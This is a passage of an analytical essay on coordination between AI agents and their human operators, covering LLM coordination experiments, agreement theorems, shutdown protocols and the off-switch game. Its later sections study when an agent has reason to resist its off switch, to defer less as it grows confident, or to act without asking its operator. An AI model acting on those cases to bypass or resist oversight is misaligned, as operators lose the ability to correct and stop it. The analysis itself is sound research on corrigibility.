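In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have focal points too. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each participant had been told either to pick an answer, to guess what a randomly chosen partner would pick, or to coordinate with that partner. The researchers asked each model every question 90 times, with the answers in three different orders.

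They measured success by the probability that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of answers available. With five possible answers, random choices score about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

Models outscored people when the instruction was simply to pick an answer, but their advantage shrank when it was to guess or coordinate. With those instructions, models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Aharon and colleagues think people used cultural associations, while the models relied more on the order and structure of the options, and on the Nottingham questions mostly on whichever answer was central in some way.

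The models' agreement when just picking an answer is weak evidence that they can coordinate, because they weren't trying to match anyone. People who just pick follow their own varied tastes, whereas models trained on similar text may agree simply because they are similar. Aharon and colleagues found that agreement rose substantially among models from the same family. A designer could make good use of such agreement, but it involves no beliefs about a partner.

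More reasoning did not improve the results. When the researchers gave GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, more room to reason, it often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first answer on the list. Because the order of the list varied, this was a poor way to match anyone. Asking for the answer most culturally relevant to humans worked better, bringing the models up to or above the human score in both cities, while asking for the most salient answer had little effect. But an equal score means only that the models agreed with each other as often as people did, possibly on different answers from the ones people chose.

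A bargaining game tests people with models more directly. Two players each decide which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and otherwise both lose 20% of it. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with choices that students had made in an earlier study. With the standard instructions, the students' side averaged 18.8 points against the 20-billion-parameter version and 32.0 against the 120-billion-parameter version, while the model earned about 28.5 in both cases. Because the students' choices were already fixed, the model's choices account for the whole difference in the students' scores. The larger version did about as well as a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player.

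The study covers more than 20 models. Its main comparison uses 2024 and 2025 versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. But the appendix also includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### A signal that arrives but has no agreed meaning

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner without earlier contact or practice. Its central experiment, Cat & Dog, separates understanding from delivery unusually well.

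Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and sees only a light bulb, which Alice can turn on or leave off without losing points. Bob then guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees a total of 5. Either player can instead end the game, which earns 1 point if Alice does it or half a point if Bob does.

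The light never fails, and Bob always sees whether Alice turned it on, but "on" could equally well mean cat or dog. If Bob guesses, and Alice gives probability q to his reading the signal correctly, her expected score from signalling is 20q − 10 points. This is more than the certain 5 points from removing the wall only if q is above 75%. Without an agreed code, she has no reason to put q above 50%, so she should remove the wall, which makes the animal a public event.

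Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then reasoned that turning the light on would usually correspond to the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that the light naturally meant a dog. Gemini always used its own code, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points over 100 games, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5.

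Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose correctly. They removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they took the half point when they saw only a light.

Hayler and colleagues then tested newer models as Alice, with different settings for how much they reason before acting. The table shows how often each one removed the wall in 100 trials.

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
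|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Reasoning helped all three models, Claude Opus 5 the most. But more reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 points to 0.9, because the model became more likely to conclude that a shared code existed. The developers of the three models in the table have since released newer ones, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, far more often than its successor.

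### Partners of the same model

The models did worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, the rate at which they removed the wall fell from more than 95% to about 50%. One might have expected copies of one model to find a shared code more easily, because two copies of one program came closest to meeting the conditions of Rubinstein's theorem.

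The copies behaved as though they shared a natural code, but most had no consistent one. Even when the same model plays both Alice and Bob, the two copies receive different prompts and may reason differently. Knowing that your partner is a copy of you is useful only if you can predict what you would do in your partner's position.

The researchers found a similar problem when each model wrote a program to play both roles. The table gives average scores in Cat & Dog. The middle column comes from three pairs of programs per model, so its individual figures are rough.

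| Model that wrote the program | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

A developer who tested only the first column would think the problem was solved. Many of the programs put the animals in alphabetical order, with cat before dog, but they ordered the states of the light differently. Some put "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so a lit bulb meant a dog. In German, even the order of the animals changes, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

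Arbitrary codes do sometimes work. In another game, the first player had to use actions A and C to signal cards 1 and 2. Programs written by different models nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.5 points out of 10. A cautious pair without a code would have earned 8. Models also did well at a game in which one player shows a card to hint at another card. As an invented example, suppose both players can see all the cards, and the hinter shows one that resembles none of the guesser's. The guesser can rule out any target for which the hinter had an obviously better hint. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human performance at such inferences, although each pair played each type of game only three times.

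The models can take a partner's point of view when the situation clearly suggests one reading, but they are worse at noticing when it suggests two. Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures partly to weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs and partly to the models not recognising that they and their partners had not agreed on a code. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

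### A shared rule, and what it costs

Hayler and colleagues improved scores in Cat & Dog by adding a short rule to both players' instructions, telling them to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. They call this a coordination-friendly definition. In a test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all 16 possible pairings scored exactly 5 with the rule. The pairings averaged 3.3 without it, and 4.3 when worked examples from other games replaced it. Each pairing played only five games, but the difference in consistency is clear.

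The rule can also make models too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can build a code, for instance by revealing the answer once and using the same signal for it afterwards. Without the rule, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the rule, both pairs revealed the answer every time and scored 50. In another game, two players must cross a fragile bridge without both staying on it for too long. The rule raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each copy waited for the other to go first.

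The ten-round game is the closest of these experiments to grounding in Clark's sense, since each round gives the players evidence of how their partner interpreted the last signal. The high scores suggest that models can build mutual understanding when they can draw on earlier rounds. The players were copies of the same model, though, and even they failed in 4% of games for Grok and 16% for GPT-5.2.

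### Beliefs about beliefs

Common p-belief depends on what each party thinks about the other's beliefs, which a successful choice doesn't reveal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a game in which each member of a group chooses a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Members can't see each other's choices or the size of the group, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical players do badly because they all correct the total at once and overshoot. In 7,150 runs with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, while more randomness in the model's output improved them.

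Riedl also gave the models individual personas and told them to think about what other agents might do. Their choices then complemented each other in ways that served the group's goal, which did not happen with personas alone. The prompt evidently changed the models' behaviour, but Riedl measured statistical relationships between the numbers they chose, and he is careful not to attribute human-like thinking to them.

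Song and colleagues propose a test aimed directly at common knowledge. Their short paper, *Who Knows Who Knows?*, appears in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), *ToM4AI 2026*. Groups of language models would explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door together. Some groups would chat freely, others would have instructions to state their own beliefs, and a third set would also have to state what the others believe and acknowledge what they know. Song and colleagues would count a group as having approximate common knowledge if three conditions hold:

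- The agents agree about the key and about each other's beliefs.
- They have exchanged acknowledgements such as "I know that you know".
- None of them has changed its mind for at least three turns.

The paper reports no results from this experiment, but it predicts that the third set of groups will do best, with at least 90% agreement. The design would need changes before it could answer the question in the paper's title. The third set of instructions asks the models to write the acknowledgements that one of the measures counts. All messages go into a transcript that every agent can see, so no agent has to wonder whether a message arrived, and the paper leaves unreliable communication to future work. The agents may also try the door only after they meet the three conditions, so the experiment can't show whether they could have opened it without meeting all three.

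None of these coordination experiments puts language models in Rubinstein's email game. The generals' version would be easy to adapt, with M = 2 and one email in ten getting lost. Some pairs of models could be limited to a single email with no reply, while others could have no limit on automatic replies. Models that calculated common p-belief correctly could attack in the first case but not in the second. Models that simply became more confident with each confirmation would attack more readily as the replies accumulated. The experimenters would have to disguise the story and change the numbers, because descriptions of the original are very probably in the models' training data.

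## Agreement in belief between a human and an AI system

An operator and an AI agent can understand each other's messages perfectly and still disagree about the facts. Suppose the online shop starts showing errors after the database switch. The agent thinks there is a 1/2 probability that the switch has to be reversed, while the operator puts it at 1/3. They may want to agree on a figure before either acts.

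Two parties agree in belief when they hold the same opinion. This does not require a bargain, in which each side promises to do something. People often make bargains because their opinions differ. For example, the buyer and seller of a stock usually disagree about its value.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann introduced his model of common knowledge in a 1976 paper, where he also proved that two parties with a common prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. This holds even if they base those probabilities on different private information and never share it.

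The proof relies on averages. Suppose it were common knowledge that the agent's probability is 1/2 and the operator's is 1/3. Then some public event has occurred, and the two probabilities have these values in every state where it occurs. The agent always knows whether a public event has occurred, so this one consists of whole cells of the agent's partition. The agent's probability is 1/2 in each of those cells, so its average over the public event is also 1/2. The same reasoning with the operator's cells gives an average of 1/3. With a common prior, both averages equal the probability conditional on the public event, so they cannot differ.

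Hearing each other's figures once is not always enough for an agent and its operator to reach agreement. In an invented example, the errors have six equally likely causes, and the switch has to be reversed only for causes 1 and 4. The agent's logs show only which pair the cause belongs to (1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6). The operator's monitoring shows only whether it is among the first three or the last three. Each knows which causes the other can tell apart, and the actual cause is 1.

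1. The agent says "1/2". It would have said "0" if the cause were 5 or 6, so both parties can now rule those out.
2. The operator says "1/3". If the cause were 4, the operator would have worked this out from the agent's message and said "1". Both can now rule out 4.
3. The agent says "1/2" again. If the cause were 3, the agent would have changed its figure to 0. Both can now rule out 3.
4. The operator says "1/2".

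After the second message, the operator and the agent have heard each other's figures but still disagree, because the operator doesn't know whether the agent will keep to its own. The agent then repeats its figure, and this changes the operator's mind.

### Estimates that are nearly common knowledge

If the two estimates are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 1 − p, as Neeman (1996) proves in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. This halves the limit of 2(1 − p) that Neeman attributes to Monderer and Samet. For p = 0.95, the limit falls from 0.10 to 0.05. When p is 1/2 or less, the older limit rules out no disagreements, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, but Neeman's still rules out some.

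His proof extends the averaging argument. If the estimates are common p-belief, each party has a set of situations in which its estimate stays the same, and each set has a probability of at least p given the other. Let q be the probability of the disputed event where the two sets overlap. The agent's estimate is an average over its set, in which the overlap has a weight of at least p. The estimate is therefore at least pq, even if the event never occurs in the rest of the set, and at most pq + (1 − p), even if it always occurs there. The same limits apply to the operator's estimate, so the two estimates differ by at most 1 − p. When p is 1, both estimates equal q, which is Aumann's theorem.

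This argument requires each set to have enough weight on average, not in every situation. This is why, as Morris found, weak common p-belief is enough for agreement results.

Neeman also gives a three-state example in which the estimates differ by exactly 1 − p, so no smaller limit holds in general. The table applies this example, with p = 0.95, to whether the database copy is sound. The agent has checked the copy, and the operator sometimes has independent proof that it is sound.

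| State | Prior probability | Agent's probability that the copy is sound | Operator's probability that the copy is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the operator has proof | 4.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Sound, but the operator has no proof | 90.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Faulty | 4.8% | 0% | 95% |

Suppose the middle state is the actual one. The agent cannot tell whether the operator has proof, and gives the middle state a probability of 0.905/0.952, or 95%. The operator cannot tell whether the copy is faulty, and by the same calculation gives the middle state 95%. The middle state is therefore 0.95-evident, and it is common 0.95-belief that the agent's estimate is 100% and the operator's is 95%.

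A difference of five percentage points can still change what the parties should do. If M is 24, the threshold for acting is 24/25, or 96%. The operator should then leave the traffic alone, however sure the agent is that the copy is sound. Close agreement matters less when both estimates are well above or well below the threshold.

### Counting the messages

Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how long it takes for estimates to become common knowledge. According to *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered this in 2005 for two parties with a common prior. If t is the largest difference between their estimates that they will tolerate, and f is the acceptable chance of a larger one, they need to exchange at most about 1/(t²f) messages, ignoring constant factors. If t and f are both 0.1, this comes to 1,000.

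The number of possible states of the world doesn't appear in the formula. Each time a message surprises a party, its estimate moves by roughly t, and with a common prior the estimate is equally likely to go up or down on average. An estimate has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't keep moving by that much for very long.

It is hard to justify assuming that a person and an AI system share a common prior. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which may bring its expectations close to its operator's on many everyday questions. But that writing reflects the priors of many people who disagree, and developers train the model further to produce the responses they want. The operator has also learned from experiences that nobody wrote down. We have no reason to expect the operator and the model to assign the same probabilities to a fault that neither has seen before.

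The published version of *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption of a common prior. It treats alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of people and AI systems face one or more tasks. Each task has D possible states and a scoring rule that gives every state a value between 0 and 1, such as a rating of how safe or helpful an outcome is. The parties announce their estimates of the score and learn from each other's announcements. They succeed if, for every task, any two estimates differ by at most t, except with a small probability f.

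Nayebi measures the distance between two parties' priors by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. If one party gives two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the prior distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The distance is 0 only if the parties have a common prior.

For two parties and one task, his upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of D + 1/(t²f²), with one term for each of two stages. In the first, the parties exchange estimates until their beliefs could have come from a common prior. Each surprising message splits a cell of someone's partition, and a partition of D states can split at most D − 1 times, so the number of messages in this stage is roughly proportional to D. In the second, they adopt that common prior and continue with a version of Aaronson's procedure.

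The following table shows how the bounds grow when t and f are both 0.1. Each additional yes-or-no fact that could affect the score doubles the number of states. The figures ignore constant factors, so they show only the rate of growth.

| Yes-or-no facts | States (D) | With a common prior | Without a common prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | About 11,000 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1,000 | About 1.1 million |
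| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 1,000 | About 1.1 trillion |

At one message per second, 11,000 messages would take about three hours and 1.1 trillion would take about 35,000 years. These are upper bounds, so the parties may finish much sooner.

The parties may also never reach agreement, which is harder to square with the theorem. Suppose neither has any private information, and one starts with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. Neither learns anything about the world from hearing the other's figure, so no cells are split, and they can disagree forever. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that, as long as the parties disagree, one of them will soon hear something surprising. A common prior would ensure this. Without one, the upper bound seems to need a further assumption, perhaps that the parties have enough evidence between them to outweigh their different starting points.

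### The least communication that could be enough

Nayebi also proves lower bounds on how much communication some problems require. Under the most general bound, some scoring rules and priors require N parties with K tasks to exchange at least about K × N² × log(1/t) bits, however they communicate.

For one operator, one AI system and one task, this is a very weak requirement. With t = 0.01, it is about seven bits, ignoring constants, which is roughly enough to write down one estimate to the nearest percentage point. An AI system that adopted the operator's estimate would need no more than that, though it would be deferring to the operator rather than drawing a conclusion from the evidence. The general bound therefore gives no reason to think two parties will struggle to agree about a single question.

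Nayebi is more concerned about the number of tasks. He concludes that aligning an AI system with all human values is intractable, and that developers should choose a small set of objectives. But growth in proportion to the number of tasks is not alarming in itself. A million tasks would require about seven million bits, less than a megabyte. The requirement becomes enormous if the number of tasks is enormous, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state of the world. If forty yes-or-no facts describe the world, that example would require more than seven trillion bits.

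Even this may be possible for a machine. In the discussion below Nayebi's post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a commenter suggests that a model could learn most of what it needs about human values from its training text. Nayebi answers that the bound applies no matter where the bits come from. The commenter replies that 30 trillion tokens (short pieces of words) contain about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. Both are right, but the commenter's point matters more in practice, because people can't answer trillions of questions from an AI system, whereas developers already train models on trillions of tokens. The bound doesn't address whether those tokens contain the right information about human values.

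Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound for a narrower class of conversations, in which the parties first establish a common prior by a particular method and then reason from it, and no single bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. For at least two tasks, they need about K × N² × (D × ν + log(1/t)) bits, where ν is the prior distance. With ν = 0.5, the term D × ν is 512 for ten yes-or-no facts and about 550 billion for forty. The lower bound is close to the upper bound for the same kind of conversation. But parties who communicate differently, for example by pointing directly to the evidence that matters, might need far fewer bits.

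### Noise and limited computation

So far the parties can do any calculation instantly. Nayebi next considers parties with limited computing power who exchange slightly noisy messages. They can score any state they are shown and draw random samples from each other's beliefs, which gives them a limited ability to imagine what the other thinks. To interpret a message, a party samples situations the other might be in, then samples again from each of those to work out how the other interpreted earlier messages. The number of samples multiplies as the conversation gets longer.

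Nayebi proves that such parties eventually agree, but his upper bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with D. A common prior removes D from the formula, but the bound still grows exponentially as t and f shrink. In his example, two parties with a common prior consider one task and accept a difference of up to 1/2 with a failure chance of 1/2. He also requires their conversation to look roughly like one between ideal reasoners. The bound is then about 10 to the power of 10^13.28 sampling and scoring operations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

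This number is an upper bound for one procedure, and another procedure might be much faster. It shows how weak the guarantee is, but it is not an estimate of how long two real parties would need.

Nayebi's lower bound for such sampling procedures is more informative. Two parties may have nearly identical priors that differ only on one very rare state. If the prior distance is one in a million, they may need about a million samples to detect the difference before sending their first message. Nayebi makes the state rare enough that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with D.

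With a prior distance of one in a million, though, the parties' initial estimates of the average score can differ by at most one in a million, so they already agree within any ordinary tolerance. The difference matters if the rare state is a disaster and the parties care about more than the average. Nayebi, who has such cases in mind, argues that in a large enough space, finite testing will always miss some rare, harmful states, and that "reward hacking", where an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is therefore inevitable somewhere. He recommends concentrating tests on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous.

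### From ideal reasoners to real ones

Neither people nor language models update their beliefs exactly as these theorems require. Nayebi studies ideal reasoners on purpose, arguing that if agreement is hard to reach even for perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power and flawless communication, then errors, noise and deception can only make it harder. In a June 2026 talk, he advised designers to avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient in the ideal case.

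His reply is convincing for the problems used in the proofs, but those are worst cases. The lower bounds show that agreement is hard to reach for some combinations of scoring rules and priors, which may not be the ones an operator meets at work. In the example of the failing shop, the parties needed to distinguish only six causes, and four messages were enough. Nayebi is optimistic about many ordinary uses, such as a coding agent, which has to write working, well-documented code but doesn't have to solve moral philosophy. He also points out that the parties can sometimes choose a scoring rule that depends only on which action is best, and so agree on what to do without agreeing on exactly how likely it is to work.

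More seriously, all these results assume a great deal of common knowledge from the start. Nayebi lists common knowledge among the foundations of his approach and assumes that the parties' partitions are common knowledge. In the example of the six causes, the operator learned something from the agent's second "1/2" only because they knew exactly how the agent's logs sort the causes. Without that knowledge, the operator might have taken the repetition for stubbornness. Operators rarely know in this detail which situations a language model can tell apart, and the model may have just as little information about its operators.

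The standard answer is to treat uncertainty about the other party's information as ordinary uncertainty about the state, but this increases D, the number of states. If the operator is unsure about twenty yes-or-no facts about how the agent interprets its inputs, D becomes about a million times larger. The announcements also have to reach everyone reliably. In Nayebi's model, noise slightly changes a number that arrives, but it never makes a message disappear without the sender knowing.

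Agreement also doesn't make an estimate correct. Parties with the same mistaken prior may agree immediately, and Nayebi's framework counts that as success. They can even agree on an uncertain estimate when their combined information would settle the question. Suppose the database copy uses format A or B with equal probability, and the shop's servers independently expect A or B with equal probability. The agent knows the format of the copy, and the operator knows which one the servers expect. Each gives a probability of 1/2 to the formats matching, and this is common knowledge, so they agree. Repeating their estimates to each other would teach them nothing, but if the agent told the operator the copy's format, the operator would know whether the two match.

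## Instructions, approval and shutdown when operator and AI system know different things

An operator can stop an agent by cutting the power to its server, without knowing what the agent knows or expects. Coordination matters only for tasks that go wrong if one party acts without the other, or if the two act on different interpretations of the same words.

| Oversight task | What the agent has to do | If a message gets lost |
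|---|---|---|
| The operator cuts the power | Nothing | The task needs no message |
| The agent stops on command | Receive the command and obey it | The agent keeps running |
| The agent runs only while the operator keeps renewing its permission | Stop when the renewals stop | The agent stops |
| Both parties switch to the new database together | Act if the operator acts, and only then | One party may act alone |
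| The agent acts on an approval with a condition | Read the condition as the operator meant it | The agent waits, perhaps while the operator goes ahead |

Under the renewal rule, the agent treats silence as a command to stop. Suppose the operator's computer renews the agent's permission every minute, and each renewal has an independent 5% chance of being lost. An agent that stops after one missed renewal will stop by accident about every 20 minutes. If it stops only after three misses in a row, accidental stops fall to about one every six days, and a deliberate stop takes at most three minutes.

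Stopping also has to be safe. An agent that stops before switching the database leaves the shop as it was. If it stops after the switch but before the operator diverts the traffic, customers keep placing orders through servers with no live database, so the safe default then is to switch back.

### One "go" message or several

The joint switch does need coordination. As an example with invented figures, suppose M = 9, so each party should act only if it is at least 90% confident that the other will. When its check passes, the agent sends the operator a single "go" and switches the database at the agreed time. The operator diverts the traffic if "go" arrives. Messages get lost 5% of the time (ε = 0.05), so the agent is 95% confident that the operator will act, and its average payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. An operator who has received "go" is certain that the agent will switch, so the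 plan works without a reply.

If M is 99, the agent needs to be 99% confident, and one message is no longer enough. But the agent can send several copies, and the operator needs to receive only one.

| Copies of "go" | Probability that all are lost | Agent's average payoff if M = 9 | Agent's average payoff if M = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

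Two copies already make the switch worthwhile, and a third removes most of the remaining risk.

Three messages help far less if each confirms the one before than if all three are copies. Suppose the agent sends "go", the operator confirms it, the agent confirms the confirmation, and both act only if all three messages arrive. That happens 86% of the time, whereas at least one of three copies arrives 99.99% of the time. The agent sends the last message and is only 95% confident that it got through, so with M = 99 it should not act even after a successful exchange. If the replies have no agreed end, the agent does not act even when M is only 9, like Rubinstein's generals.

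Another remedy is to reduce M, the loss from acting alone. A single message is enough under Morris and Shin's threshold when ε = 0.05 and M is below 19. If the agent watches the traffic itself and switches back when none arrives within thirty seconds, M may well fall from 99 to below 19, and one copy of "go" would then be enough.

### Copies of an ambiguous instruction

Sending copies works only if the copies fail independently. Suppose the operator tells the agent to switch "when the queue is empty", meaning the queue of customer orders. The agent also handles a queue of support emails and has a 2% chance of watching that one instead. The operator diverts the traffic when the order queue empties.

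With M = 99, the operator should switch only if the agent is at least 99% likely to switch at the same moment. The ambiguity limits this probability to 98%, however many copies of the instruction the operator sends. Even with perfect delivery, the operator's average payoff from switching is 0.98 − 0.02 × 99 = −1.

As with grounding, the operator needs to ask a question that the agent would answer differently under the two readings, such as how many items are in the queue. If the shop has 40 open orders and the agent answers "3", the operator can see that the agent has a different queue in mind. The operator could also write "the order queue" in the first place, which takes less effort.

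### The off-switch game

The operator can cut the power without the agent's cooperation only if the agent cannot prevent it. An agent built to complete a task may have a reason to try, since it can't complete the task once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent would leave its off switch alone.

Their game has a human and a robot, which correspond to the operator and the agent here. The agent moves first. It can take an action without consulting the operator, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the operator to either allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth U to the operator, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The agent wants whatever is best for the operator, but only the operator knows U.

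Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that U is 10 and a 20% chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent waits, an operator who always chooses correctly will allow the action if U is 10 and stop it if U is −20, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such an operator, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Greater confidence reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Because the agent learns from the operator's choice whether U is positive, they compare the result to the decision theory theorem that free information never has negative value.

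This argument depends on the operator's choice being related to U. If shutdowns were random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier approach by Soares and colleagues, which at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Operators also make mistakes. In the invented example, suppose the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the stakes. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which is more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below 1/3. If the agent becomes 95% sure that U is 10, acting at once is worth 8.5, and the agent should wait only if the operator errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder kind of error, which is more common when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off. An agent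 that is certain of U should wait only for an operator who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, describe the result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too sure of what a fallible human wants has less reason to let the human switch it off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent learns about the operator's preferences from what the operator communicates. The paper similarly concludes that an agent never bypasses a fully rational operator, but defers to one with limited rationality only if the agent is uncertain.

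The agent's uncertainty is an uncomfortable basis for a safeguard, because it shrinks as the agent learns what its operator wants. The agent then has reason to tolerate fewer of the operator's mistakes. It may also be very sure about U but wrong, which is when an operator most needs the switch.

### When the agent knows something the operator does not

In the off-switch game, the operator knows everything relevant to the decision, but real operators often approve actions whose details only the agent has seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each party have private information but still assumes that both want the same outcome and that the operator is rational.

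In the File Deletion game, an agent has code meant to delete the operator's files. Only the operator knows whether their system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
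| **Version 2.0** | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code. For an operator with version 1.0, running it has an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so they should refuse. For an operator with version 2.0, the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they should approve. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

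The agent and operator do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The operator answers as before. This adds the 3 points for legacy code on version 1.0, so the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. Bypassing the operator on legacy code is therefore in the operator's interest, even though the operator is perfectly rational.

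The agent bypasses the operator here because the two can't share what they know. If the agent could add the word "legacy" or "modern" to its request, the operator would approve only the two combinations that work, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The agent could then always ask. A request for approval is more useful when it includes the relevant facts.

### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues call a party's observations redundant if they add nothing about the situation to what the other party has observed. If the agent's observations are redundant, there is a best plan in which it always asks the operator, and if the operator's are redundant, there is a best plan in which the agent never asks. In both cases the better-informed party can make the decision, even if it doesn't know everything. If a party can report everything it has observed, this has the same effect as redundancy,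 because the other party then has that information too.

When the operator learns more, the agent should sometimes ask less often. In a variant of File Deletion, there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code. Type A works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B works on 1.1 and 2.0. If the operator can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the operator can see the whole number, the average rises to 4/3, but the agent should now run type A without asking. The operator now approves requests on version 1.1 because type B works there, so if the agent asked to run type A, the operator would approve it on 1.1, where it fails, and reject it on 1.0, where it works.

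Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, an agent offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. An agent that can distinguish few, some and many bugs should ask unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few.

Even letting the agent say more can reduce how often it asks. The next table adapts an example from Garber and colleagues. The agent has code of type X, Y or Z, the operator has one of four systems, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. Each entry is the payoff from running the code.

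| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| **System 2** | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| **System 3** | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| **System 4** | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent may attach a label to its request. The best plan depends on how many labels it has.

| Labels available | Best plan | Average payoff | How often the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always ask; the operator approves only on system 4 | 5 | 100% |
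| Two | Ask about X and Y with a label for each; run Z at once | 6.58 | 67% |
| Three | Always ask, with a label for each type | 6.92 | 100% |

With two labels, the agent uses them for X and Y, where a mistake is worst. It could still ask about Z by giving Z the same label as Y, but the operator would then refuse Z on system 3, where it would have worked. (These two plans tie under the original payoffs, so the adaptation makes Z slightly more valuable on system 3 to break the tie.) Garber and colleagues also make Z much more common than X and Y, with higher stakes for the rare types, so that the agent almost never asks. In another of their examples, limiting what the operator can say to the agent makes the agent ask less.

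How much this matters depends on how far the average payoff falls when the agent is required to always ask. With two labels, it falls only from 6.58 to 6.5. In the File Deletion game, it falls from 1.75 to 1. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the plan with the highest payoff isn't necessarily the best one. An operator who isn't sure that the payoffs are right might willingly give up 0.08 points to keep the final say.

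These examples prove that more information or communication can backfire, but they don't establish how often this happens in practice.

### What the models take for granted

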